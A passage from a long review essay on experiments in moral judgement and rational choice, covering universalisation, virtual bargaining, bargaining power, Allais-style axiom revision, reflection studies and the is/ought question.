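However, 55% of these participants accepted John's act every time and 18% rejected it every time, and the researchers fitted their formula only to the other 27%. Choosing people whose answers changed guarantees some change, but not that it comes at the danger zone, so the pattern is still informative. The formula fitted better when the researchers replaced the idealised values of U with other participants' ratings of how things would go (AIC 609 against 621). Both versions have the same two parameters, so this difference means that the answers are about 400 times as probable under the version with ratings. This comparison is between two versions of universalisation, so it doesn't show how much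 better universalisation fits than its rivals.

A further experiment tested whose welfare counts. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would kill the fish if too many people used it. Losing the fish wouldn't hurt his business, so if universalisation concerns only John's welfare, whether others want the oil should make little difference. It also shouldn't matter on a Kantian version, which condemns acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them. Yet 71% of participants accepted his using the oil when the others weren't interested in it, and 42% when they were. Participants seem to have considered everyone who uses the lake.

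An ordinary concern for consequences could also explain the fishing results, because if John's example might tempt the others, his act would be worse when more people want the hook. The story rules out his tempting them, and the researchers dropped participants who failed questions about this and other details. This removed nearly two fifths of the sample in the first comparison and half in the harder test, so the results describe people who accepted some rather artificial premises.

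In a version for children aged four to eleven, a boy wants to take a stone from a path, and nobody is there to copy him. Children were more likely to allow it when no one else wanted a stone than when others did. But of the 180 children who heard both stories, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

### When to stop following a rule

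Resource-rational contractualism predicts that when the stakes rise, people will switch from applying a rule to imagining a negotiation, which is called virtual bargaining. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat virtual bargaining as one way people judge whether someone may break a rule.

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) shows how researchers vary such cases. In its story, a man offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. The ten kinds of damage range from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and each participant judged all ten with a single sum on offer. Another part of the study measured how much compensation people would demand. Researchers can use these amounts to estimate what the neighbour would accept without relying on the moral judgements they are trying to predict.

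In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave people a case that they could judge either by bargaining or by following a standard rule, and compared models of how they judged it. Two hypothetical cases show how the models differ. In both, Hank's neighbour isn't home to ask. In the first, Hank would hand over $50 and the neighbour would have settled for $20. In the second, the amounts are $50,000 and $20,000.

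| Model | May Hank do it for $50? | May Hank do it for $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | No | No |
| Always bargain | Yes | Yes |
| Bargain only when the stakes are high | No | Yes |
| Bargain only when the stakes are low | Yes | No |

About a third of participants fitted the switching pattern the theory predicts, about a third always followed the rule, and the rest always bargained. The model in which people bargain only when the stakes are low did not fit the data. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) also found that, in two dilemmas, people moved from a general rule to a more effortful method as the stakes rose. The evidence for language models was mixed.

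Some people do switch as the theory predicts, but two thirds of Trujillo and colleagues' participants didn't switch. To explain those participants, the theory would need a separate measure of how hard each person finds bargaining.

Even people whose answers change as the stakes rise may not be switching methods. Suppose someone always adds up gains and losses, and counts breaking a rule as a loss of $1,000. She would refuse at $50 and agree at $50,000, as would someone who starts to bargain when the stakes rise. To tell the two apart, a researcher could keep the sums the same but make the neighbour someone who would refuse at any price. The bargainer should then say no, while the person who adds up gains and losses might still say yes. The researcher could also time the answers, since a person who switches to a harder method should slow down.

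### Bargaining power

Contractualist theories that start from people's actual positions also predict that someone with more bargaining power may fairly ask for more. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, tested this in five preregistered experiments with 3,025 Americans, publishing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one has to climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose, so he has less bargaining power.

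The Nash formula shows why this matters. Suppose the ring is worth 100 to Frank, the watch is worth 20 to Sam, and either man would lose 10 by climbing down.

| Who climbs down | Frank's gain | Sam's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 90 | 20 | 110 | 1,800 |
| Sam | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1,000 |

The sum is the same either way, so a simple utilitarian model has no preference. The product is higher if Frank goes.

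Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to do the unpleasant job. Across seven stories, the average was 60 when the stronger party asked and 42 when the weaker one did. The averages for flatly refusing to do the job were 53 for the stronger party and 32 for the weaker one. These results count against models in which people judge as if both sides had equal power, such as those that place the bargainers behind a veil of ignorance, because such models predict no difference.

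The effect was smaller when one party was stronger because he had better alternatives rather than because he had less to lose. In five stories of this kind, the averages were 41 and 32 for refusing, and 54.5 and 52 for asking. In one of them, about a broken heating system before a snowstorm, neither difference was statistically significant.

Le Pargneux and Cushman also predicted that a refusal by the weaker party would seem worse the more he had at stake, but it didn't. When they raised Frank's loss from a bracelet to a gold chain to a wedding ring, and made similar changes in the other stories, the average ratings were 33, 31 and 31. It isn't clear that this failure damages the bargaining theory much. If the ring is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the products are 19,800 and 10,000, and the formula still picks Frank. When two people can't divide a job, who should do it depends only on which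 of them has more at stake, however large the difference.

The same fact makes it hard to tell what participants were thinking. They might believe that whoever benefits most should do the work, which Le Pargneux and Cushman consider a plausible shortcut. This rule gives the same answer as the formula, but participants could apply it without thinking about negotiation. The researchers also can't rule out a utilitarian explanation that makes further assumptions about how much each man enjoys his gain, though they think it unlikely.

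Money allows a more precise test because people can divide it as finely as they like. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked people to choose the morally best way to split a fixed sum between two others. When the two had to negotiate, people's judgements strongly favoured the one with the better bargaining position, and classic bargaining models predicted these judgements precisely. When the money was a donation, so that neither could gain by walking away, people instead favoured equality or the worse-off party. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same pattern among 6,304 people in nine countries.

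This is stronger evidence than the story about the well, because the rule "whoever benefits most should do the work" doesn't predict how much money each side should get. The reversal is also evidence against two simpler explanations: that people always favour the disadvantaged, which doesn't fit their judgements about the negotiations, and that they apply the Nash formula everywhere, which doesn't fit their judgements about the donations. A complete model must therefore also explain how people decide which sort of situation they are in.

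### Coherence among principles

The models above use one method at a time to produce a judgement. *Computational models of ethical decision-making* (Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker, 2017) instead proposes a model of reflective equilibrium that considers several ethical principles together and resolves conflicts between them according to the context. The model uses *constraint satisfaction*, which means it looks for the set of views that satisfies the most links between them, or the most important ones.

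The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a simple version. If two ideas support each other, a person should accept both or reject both, and if they conflict, she should accept one and reject the other. Each of these links has a weight, and the best set of views is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight.

Ruth's father has told her in confidence about his eyesight, and she is deciding whether to tell the doctor. Telling the doctor fits with protecting strangers (weight 5), keeping quiet fits with respecting confidences (3), and telling conflicts with keeping quiet (6). Ruth also has independent reasons to accept the principles of protecting strangers (4) and respecting confidences (2). Her best set of views is to tell the doctor, accept the principle about strangers and reject the one about confidences, for a total of 18. If her father drives only on an empty farm track,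 the weight of the link between telling and protecting strangers might fall to 1. Her best set is then to keep quiet and accept both principles, for a total of 15.

Horty's ranked rules could give the same two verdicts as the coherence model. But in his logic a defeated rule stays in place, whereas in the coherence model Ruth stops accepting the principle about confidences once she decides to tell. A researcher could therefore ask people, before and after they decide, how much keeping a confidence matters. A drop in the rating among those who chose to tell would favour the coherence model. To predict who would tell, the researcher would first need the weight of each link, perhaps from people's ratings of each link on its own.

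Another way to test for coherence is to check whether a person's judgements are consistent across many cases. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, repeatedly gave people a wartime dilemma in which sacrificing civilians would save soldiers. People could compromise by sacrificing some civilians to save more soldiers, but not the maximum number. Many did, and their judgements satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, which requires roughly that choices never form a cycle.

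The rival is Joshua Greene's dual-process model, in which quick emotional reactions compete with slower cost-benefit reasoning. Greene answered that his model allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, respond that it can't produce compromises that respect the axioms of rational choice. Whoever is right, it is useful to ask each person for many judgements, because a long series of consistent compromises is harder to explain than a single one, which both sides can explain.

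### Watching people plan

If researchers can see what people consider before they answer, they can distinguish between models that predict the same final decision. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues devised a task for this in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, and the group used it again in four larger experiments published in 2022.

The player moves a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each place the spider might land hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, the player can click on places to see their values, but each click causes a three-second delay. There are only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so researchers can learn far more about a person's method from the clicks than from the route.

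The optimal model chooses clicks by their value, as in the theory of metareasoning, and considers where each click might lead. The researchers compared it with a short-sighted version that considers only the next click and with combinations of well-known shortcuts, such as always exploring the route that looks best so far and stopping once a route is good enough. They fitted each model to four fifths of a person's rounds and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested it on every round.

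In the first experiment, with 95 people, the optimal model predicted the held-out clicks better than any other model. The second-best model, which explores the best-looking route first, scored more than 1,250 units of log-likelihood lower. Each unit corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in the probability of the data, so over roughly 2,400 rounds, the optimal model gave a typical round's sequence of clicks a probability about 1.7 times as high. The short-sighted model scored more than 3,981 units below the optimal model. But the individual results were much closer, with the optimal model fitting best for 45 people and some version of best-route-first fitting best for 41.

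In the later experiments, the researchers changed where the large gains and losses could be, which changed the best way to search, and people adapted. When the extreme values were at the ends of the routes and players could click anywhere, they tended to look at the ends first. The optimal model beat combinations of shortcuts in seven of eight environments. The exception was an environment in the second experiment, where best-route-first won by 2,150 units.

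People also preferred to look at places in the order they would reach them, even when this had no advantage. In one condition, 92% of their clicks followed that order, compared with 76% for the optimal model. Adding this preference to the models as an extra parameter improved their predictions.

The preference appeared again in a new task, in which 93 people planned a road trip and typed in city names to see hotel prices. With the preference included, the optimal model fit people's behaviour best, by 295 units, but without it a simple shortcut fit best. The researchers also used the clicks to estimate how much each person wanted to avoid clicking, although they had set the delay themselves. So the experiments are good evidence that people adapt their planning to the situation, and weaker evidence that people correctly judge how much planning is worth the effort.

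### From a good fit to a good norm

The spider task also has a score, so researchers can measure how well people planned, whichever model describes them. In the first experiment, people averaged only 0.92 points less than the best possible result for their number of clicks. The question about John's fishing hook has no such score. Most participants in the harder fishing test never changed their answer, but that alone doesn't show that universalisation is a bad ideal.

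The bargaining experiments show the opposite danger, because the models predict people's judgements well but the judgements themselves may be biased. Le Pargneux and Cushman point out that these judgements may help unfair arrangements persist, because people excuse the strong and are strict with the weak. They suggest that fighting inequality may require going against some of our moral intuitions.

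People may not act on these judgements, since what they say about hypothetical cases often differs from what they do. *Contractualist Moral Decision Making* (Le Pargneux, 2021) reports three experiments in which 2,764 people played a game for real money, based on the dilemma of painting a neighbour's house blue. Their decisions were consistent with contractualism and hard to explain by consequences or rules alone. This is reassuring, but a game between strangers over the internet still differs greatly from Ruth's situation in the kitchen, because she and her father will go on doing each other favours for years and nobody will tell her exactly how many scrapes it takes before someone gets hurt.

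A useful next test of the norm itself would be to tell participants that bargaining power had shaped their ratings and ask whether they still stood by those ratings.

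## Experiments on reflection: do people change their minds, and do they accept the norm?

Economists have tested whether people accept the rules of rational choice by showing them that some of their choices break a rule, then letting them change the choices, reject the rule or do neither. In related experiments on moral judgement, psychologists have shown people an argument or encouraged them to think harder, then checked whether their answers changed.

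### A rule with an argument on each side

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in which many people break a rule that sounds obvious. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and her prize depends on the option she chose beforehand. She chooses between A and B, then between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
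| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. According to the *sure-thing principle*, this is a mistake. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. So someone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

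Leonard Savage, the American statistician who made this principle part of his theory of rational choice, broke it himself when Allais gave him such problems. After thinking again, he reversed one choice and decided that he had corrected an error. Allais saw no error in the original choices. In his view, A makes the person a millionaire for certain, and she would bitterly regret giving that up for B if she drew ticket 1. C will probably pay nothing anyway, so she may as well accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a much larger prize.

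In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested which argument ordinary people find convincing. They gave 29 people a problem like this one, showed each person the argument against her choice, and let her choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. The sample was small and the prizes were imaginary, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments confirmed the result. In one of them, 60 of 147 people broke the principle at first, and 32 of those 60 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. But 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to Allais's pattern after reading his. With two other switches, 61 people broke the principle at the end, almost the same number as at the start.

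### Choosing the rule first

In Slovic and Tversky's test, the experimenter supplies the argument, so people may change their choices to be polite. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead used people's own earlier decisions. They paid 110 people, mostly undergraduates, to go through three stages:

1. Each person decided which rules, or *axioms*, she wanted to make choices for her. If she adopted "A over B and B over C means A over C", then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C on her behalf. Otherwise she would make that last choice herself.
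2. She made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked lotteries that often lead people to break the rules.
3. She saw each of her conflicts on the screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

People adopted each of the six rules at a rate between 82% and 90%. Adopting a rule didn't help them follow it, since they broke the rules they had adopted 30% of the time and the ones they hadn't adopted 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. This produced 468 conflicts. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of them and gave up the rule in 13%. In 37% they left the conflict in place. The results varied a lot between rules:

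| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consistency*: if you choose A over B once, do so every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| *Irrelevant alternatives*: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| *Transitivity*: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| *Branch independence*: ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it pays | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
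| *Independence*: if you choose A over B, don't switch when both are mixed with the same third lottery | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| *Dominance*: choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The overall figure of 47% depends on which questions the researchers asked, because dominance and independence account for 62% of the conflicts and people usually didn't change their choices to fit either. The dominance result is especially odd because dominance was the most popular rule in the first stage. In about half of the dominance conflicts, people kept both the rule, which picks the better lottery, and their choice of the worse one.

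Fatigue may partly explain why people left conflicts alone. They did so 31% of the time when they first faced a conflict for a given rule and 40% the last time, though that difference could be chance. In a version where making one's own choice cost $1, people had more conflicts to deal with, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. Other people may not have understood why their choices broke the rule, since the three rules people were least likely to act on all involve mixing lotteries.

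Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested whether people were simply agreeing with whatever rule was on the screen by offering them the opposite of each rule, such as "A over B and B over C means C over A". People adopted these opposite rules about 11% of the time. When their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had adopted, they changed the choices in only 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. So most people in the laboratory noticed what the rules meant.

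An online version with 500 people, which tested only independence, gave less reassuring results. 75% adopted independence as a rule and 25% adopted its opposite, but when choices conflicted with either rule, people changed them to fit it 31% of the time. If people are as willing to revise towards a bad rule as towards a good one, their revisions are weak evidence that the good one is a norm.

Slovic and Tversky considered the idea that the better people understand a sound rule, the more readily they will accept it. The online study gives this idea mixed support. People who did better on questions about the instructions were more likely to adopt independence and less likely to adopt its opposite. But Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave a version of the *Cognitive Reflection Test* (CRT), which tests whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together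 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People with above-average scores were, if anything, less deferential to the rule. They changed their choices in 27% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 30%, compared with 36% and 17% for people with below-average scores.

### Mistakes or intentions?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new preregistered experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules. But the evidence that people regard violations as mistakes was good for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complex rules even when someone points them out. If so, a person who keeps her choice hasn't rejected the rule.

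Herweg and colleagues think the original design favoured the rules. The silly opposites may have made the standard rules look better by comparison, and only people who had adopted a rule and then broken it got a chance to revise. Someone who never wanted the rule, broke it and would have gone on breaking it didn't count as evidence against it. Herweg and colleagues dropped the opposites and let everyone revise everything. They also chose lotteries where a person might have a reason to break the rule. In this example, the state of the world determines what both lotteries pay:

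| | State 1 (18%) | State 2 (20%) | State 3 (42%) | State 4 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so by the dominance rule the first is better. But anyone who takes it has a 20% chance of ending up in state 4, where they get nothing and know that the other lottery would have paid €30. Someone who hates regret might choose the second lottery for that reason.

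Herweg and colleagues classified 948 cases, one for each of 237 people under each of four rules. In 59% of them, the person never broke the rule. In another 25%, the person broke the rule and then clearly settled the conflict. The violation counted as a mistake if they adopted the rule and corrected their choices, and as intentional if they rejected the rule and kept breaking it. About 70% of these clear cases were intentional violations. Dominance was the exception, with mistakes and intentional violations about equally common.

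The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they studied different groups. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who wanted to follow a rule, and many of those people corrected their choices. Herweg and colleagues included people who never wanted to follow it, and their lotteries gave people a reason not to. Herweg and colleagues also define someone who keeps both the rule and the choices that break it as neither making a mistake nor acting intentionally, although such people made up over a third of Nielsen and Rehbeck's results. It seems that most people accept simple rules such as transitivity on reflection, but many don't accept every rule that expected utility theory needs.

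### Does reflection change moral judgements?

Greene's dual-process model attributes cost-benefit moral judgments to slower reasoning, so it predicts that reflection will make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012) by having people take the Cognitive Reflection Test either before or after judging moral dilemmas. Solving the test's puzzles first was meant to put people in a reflective frame of mind. In one dilemma, the captain of a damaged submarine can save his crew only by shooting an injured man who will die anyway.

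People who did the puzzles first were more accepting of the sacrifice. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, a student project, reviews later attempts to repeat this, including one by Attie and Knobe and one by Fereday, and adds another with 160 people and less familiar puzzles. These are the average ratings, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable):

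| Experiment | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira | 2.74 | 2.96 |

None of the three later differences is statistically significant, and two are in the opposite direction to the original. Paxton and other colleagues replicated the original result in 2014 with a different dilemma, but the balance of evidence is against the effect.

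This doesn't prove that reflection has no influence. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, point out that the methods in such experiments may fail to make people reflect. Solving three short puzzles is a weak treatment compared with spending an evening thinking a question through on paper. Experimenters have also directly controlled how long people take to answer. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait. The first group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the second 45.3%. The difference is not significant, and its direction is again the opposite of what Greene's model predicts.

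Comparing two groups can hide individual changes of mind that cancel out, so Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) took two answers from each person. Participants had to give the first quickly while holding a pattern in memory, then could think for as long as they liked before giving the second. Most people gave the same answer twice. Most of those whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time, so they hadn't needed the extra thought to overcome an emotional reaction. One weakness of the method is that people may not want to change an answer they committed to a minute earlier.

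A more reliable finding is that people who are reflective by habit, who tend to score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, accept such sacrifices more often. But this finding depends on the question asked. Gouiran and Cova describe two studies by Edward Royzman and colleagues in which people with higher scores were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29). They were no more likely to call it required (−0.03 and −0.13), as a utilitarian normally would. Gouiran and Cova explain this by proposing that reflective people are more lenient in general. In two studies with 455 and 428 people, those with a more reflective style also judged small, clear-cut wrongs less harshly, and this leniency helped explain their answers to the dilemmas.

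So even the reliable correlation is poor evidence that careful thinking leads to utilitarianism. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) had already objected to tying a way of thinking to a type of conclusion. A person can think hard about duties as well as about total welfare, and may decide, after a long struggle, that she must keep a promise whatever the consequences.

### Thinking about reasons

A standard dilemma can't easily separate concern for consequences from concern for moral norms, because more of one looks like less of the other. Ng, Luke and Gawronski, in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), used a method called the CNI model to pull them apart. It has three numbers:

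- C is the probability that consequences decide a person's answer.
- N is the probability that a moral norm decides it, if consequences don't.
- I is the probability that she prefers to do nothing, if neither decides it.

Suppose a norm forbids an act that would have good results overall. Then:

P(refuses to act) = (1 − C) × [N + (1 − N) × I]

With C at 0.2, N at 0.3 and I at 0.5, the probability of refusing is 52%. If reflection raises N to 0.5, that probability rises to 60%. If reflection instead raises I to 0.7, so that people just become more reluctant to act, the probability rises to 63%. A researcher couldn't tell the two changes apart from this dilemma alone.

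The solution is to add dilemmas in which a norm requires action, such as helping someone in need, even though acting would make the overall outcome worse. The probability of acting is then (1 − C) × [N + (1 − N) × (1 − I)]. This probability again starts at 52%, but it rises to 60% if people have come to care more about norms and falls to 41% if they have become more reluctant to act.

Ng and colleagues asked some people to think about reasons for their answer and others to rely on their intuitions. The final samples were 165, 249 and 503 people, each of whom judged 48 dilemmas, according to a news report on the research, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one. In the third experiment, people who thought about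 their intuitions did not become more sensitive to norms, and differences in response time didn't consistently account for the effect. What people thought about therefore seems to matter more than how long they thought.

This is nearly the opposite of what the dual-process model predicts, and it is better evidence than the puzzle experiments because it held up three times. But people may have cited norms because a rule such as "do not lie" is easier to put into words than a judgement about outcomes. The researchers didn't control which reasons people considered. The model also depends on the assumption that participants agree with the researchers about which norm applies and which outcome is better.

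### Good arguments and bad ones

The number of utilitarian answers is a poor measure of good reasoning, since philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true. Experiments would do better to vary the strength of an argument, because a careful person should be more persuaded by a strong argument than by a weak one, whichever moral theory is right.

In a second experiment, Paxton and colleagues had people read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together in secret, with consent and contraception. Some then read a strong argument that the act was acceptable because disgust at incest evolved as a defence against birth defects, which weren't a risk here. Others read a weak argument, that such acts increase the amount of love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among people who had been given time to think. This would support the hope that reflection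 improves moral reasoning.

This result did not replicate either. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, 347 in the first and 717 in the second. Some students had two minutes to reflect and others had no time. In the first replication, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect made a difference. In the second, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive than the weak one, but having time to reflect did not increase its advantage.

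Incest may be an unusually hard case. It is a standard example in research on *moral dumbfounding*, in which people stick to a judgement that they can't support with a reason. Some psychologists reply that these people do have a reason, which is that the act could cause harm, and that they don't believe the assurance that it won't. *Reasons or Rationalisations* checked whether participants stated a harm-based reason, endorsed the principle behind it and applied it consistently. Few did all three. This is a useful process criterion because applying a reason to an inconvenient case takes more commitment than producing one when asked. The other participants may still have had a reason other than harm for their judgement.

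### When a case defeats a principle

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) reported a clearer case of people changing their minds. Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever saves the most lives. They then considered a dilemma in which a surgeon could save several patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. Nearly everyone judged this wrong, and afterwards people endorsed the principle less strongly. The change was still there several hours later.

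This is the adjustment that Rawls and Goodman described, and it happened without anyone telling participants to make their views consistent. In most of the revisions in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people did the opposite, keeping the rule and changing their choice. Both results could arise from people following Goodman's advice to give up whichever they are more willing to lose, the rule or the judgment about the case. Few people care much about a choice between two $10 lotteries, but most are very sure that surgeons shouldn't kill healthy people for their organs.

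The experiment doesn't show what people believed instead. Someone who thinks "save the most lives, but don't use a person as a means" has improved her principle, while someone who only marks a lower number on the scale has noticed a problem without solving it. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking participants to state their revised principle, then using it to predict their judgement of a new case.

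### Philosophers and the order of cases

If practice at reflection makes moral judgement more stable, professional philosophers should be hard to sway with irrelevant details. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 by changing the order in which they presented well-known cases, including those in which someone diverts a runaway trolley or pushes a man into its path. People who judge the pushing case first tend to be harsher about diverting the trolley, probably because they want to treat the two cases alike.

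The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities. It also changed which general principles the philosophers accepted. For example, the doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which supports treating the two trolley cases differently. Philosophers were less likely to endorse this doctrine if they had just seen the cases in an order that encouraged them to judge both alike.

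In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested framing. In a classic problem by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. People like a programme much better when it is described as saving 200 of them than when it is described as letting 400 die, although the outcome is the same. Framing and order both substantially affected philosophers' answers, no less than those of other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it, but this didn't reduce the effects. Nor were the effects smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

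This is a clear failure of the stability test, and it is also awkward for reflective equilibrium. A philosopher can reach coherent views either by judging the cases alike and rejecting the doctrine or by distinguishing the cases and accepting it. Either way she has followed the method, but the position she reaches depends partly on the order of the questions, much as results in the formal model depend on the starting point.

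Philosophers may still reason better than others in general, because the studies concern only a few difficult cases and a survey gives a philosopher much less time than she would spend on an article. Researchers have observed ethicists' conduct to study a separate question, whether training in ethics changes how people behave.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if everyone agreed about these results, they would still disagree about whether the results bear on how people *ought* to reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* notes that some philosophers deny that the science of moral judgement is relevant to what is right, on the grounds that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

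The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen took nearly the opposite view in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We justify a norm of reasoning by showing that it fits people's considered intuitions about which inferences are good, as Goodman said.
2. Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying ability to reason have to rely on the same intuitions.
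3. The norm and the ability therefore match, so no experiment can show that ordinary people's underlying ability is faulty.

Cohen compared reasoning to grammar. English speakers make slips when they are tired, but it would be strange to say they are all wrong about English, because their usage determines what is correct. He attributed apparent irrationality in experiments to slips, ignorance of specialised techniques such as statistics, illusions the experimenter had set up, or the experimenter's use of the wrong norm.

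Some of the revision data fit this well. When people see that they have broken transitivity or irrelevant alternatives, they usually correct the choice and keep the rule, just as a speaker corrects a slip. But the argument works only if considered intuitions settle, and often they don't. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants kept both the dominance rule and the choices that broke it in about half of the conflicts between the two. After thinking about Allais's problem, some people agree with Savage and others with Allais. Philosophers' intuitions about double effect depend on the order in which they read the cases. A defender of Cohen could say that these people haven't reflected for long enough, but she would then have to define "long enough" without assuming which norm they should end up accepting.

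People may also settle on bad rules of reasoning. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman's account because some people would accept the gambler's fallacy even after reflection and would still be wrong about how a roulette wheel behaves.

In *Subtracting "Ought" from "Is"* (2011), the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans made a different criticism of how the field uses norms. When several norms could apply to a task, researchers often use people's behaviour to choose between them. Elqayam and Evans's best-known example is a task with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants say which cards they would turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other". In standard logic the answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 4 can break the rule. Many people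 choose A and 4 instead. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that this can be a sensible choice for someone who wants the most information about the rule when As and 4s are rare. A researcher who concludes that the information norm must be the right one because people follow it has inferred how people ought to reason from how they do reason, without an argument for that step.

Elqayam and Evans recommended that psychologists describe how people think without evaluating it. This would remove the bad inference, but it would also remove many people's reason for doing the research. Baron's programme, for example, can't start without a norm. He thinks norms should be justified by argument and not behaviour, so on his view, how many people chose the second of Herweg and colleagues' lotteries has no bearing on whether they should have.

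This seems right about the number of people, but it leaves out what their reasons can add. The usual argument for dominance treats "nothing" as the same outcome in every state, but for someone who rejects the rule to avoid regret, nothing is worse when the other lottery would have paid €30. A defender of the rule then has to argue that rational people should ignore such regret, or else count it as part of the outcome. An experiment can reveal an objection that a theorist has missed, though it can't decide which side is correct.

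The economist Itzhak Gilboa suggested a compromise in 2010, which Herweg and colleagues adopt. A person's behaviour is irrational *for her* if she would want to change it after hearing the analysis explained. This connects the experiments' "is" to an "ought" by adding the premise that people should follow the principles they would accept after an explanation. By this standard, Savage's first answer to Allais was irrational because he later wanted to change it, but it isn't irrational to hear both arguments and still choose A and D. The standard is too generous, though, to people who don't understand the explanation. If Bayle and colleagues are right that the complex rules are hard to grasp, some people will count as rational only because they were confused.

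Gilboa's standard is also too permissive about moral views. Suppose Ruth hears every argument for considering the cyclist's safety and still thinks that only her own evenings matter. She has made no mistake by this standard, and the people on the road would have good reason to want a different one.

Evidence can more safely be used to question a judgement than to support one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results show that some philosophers' verdicts are unreliable if we assume only that the order in which cases are presented has no bearing on what is right. Utilitarians, contractualists and defenders of double effect can all accept that assumption. The results therefore give each of them a reason to trust those verdicts less, but no reason to prefer one verdict to the other.

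## Recording reasoning as it happens

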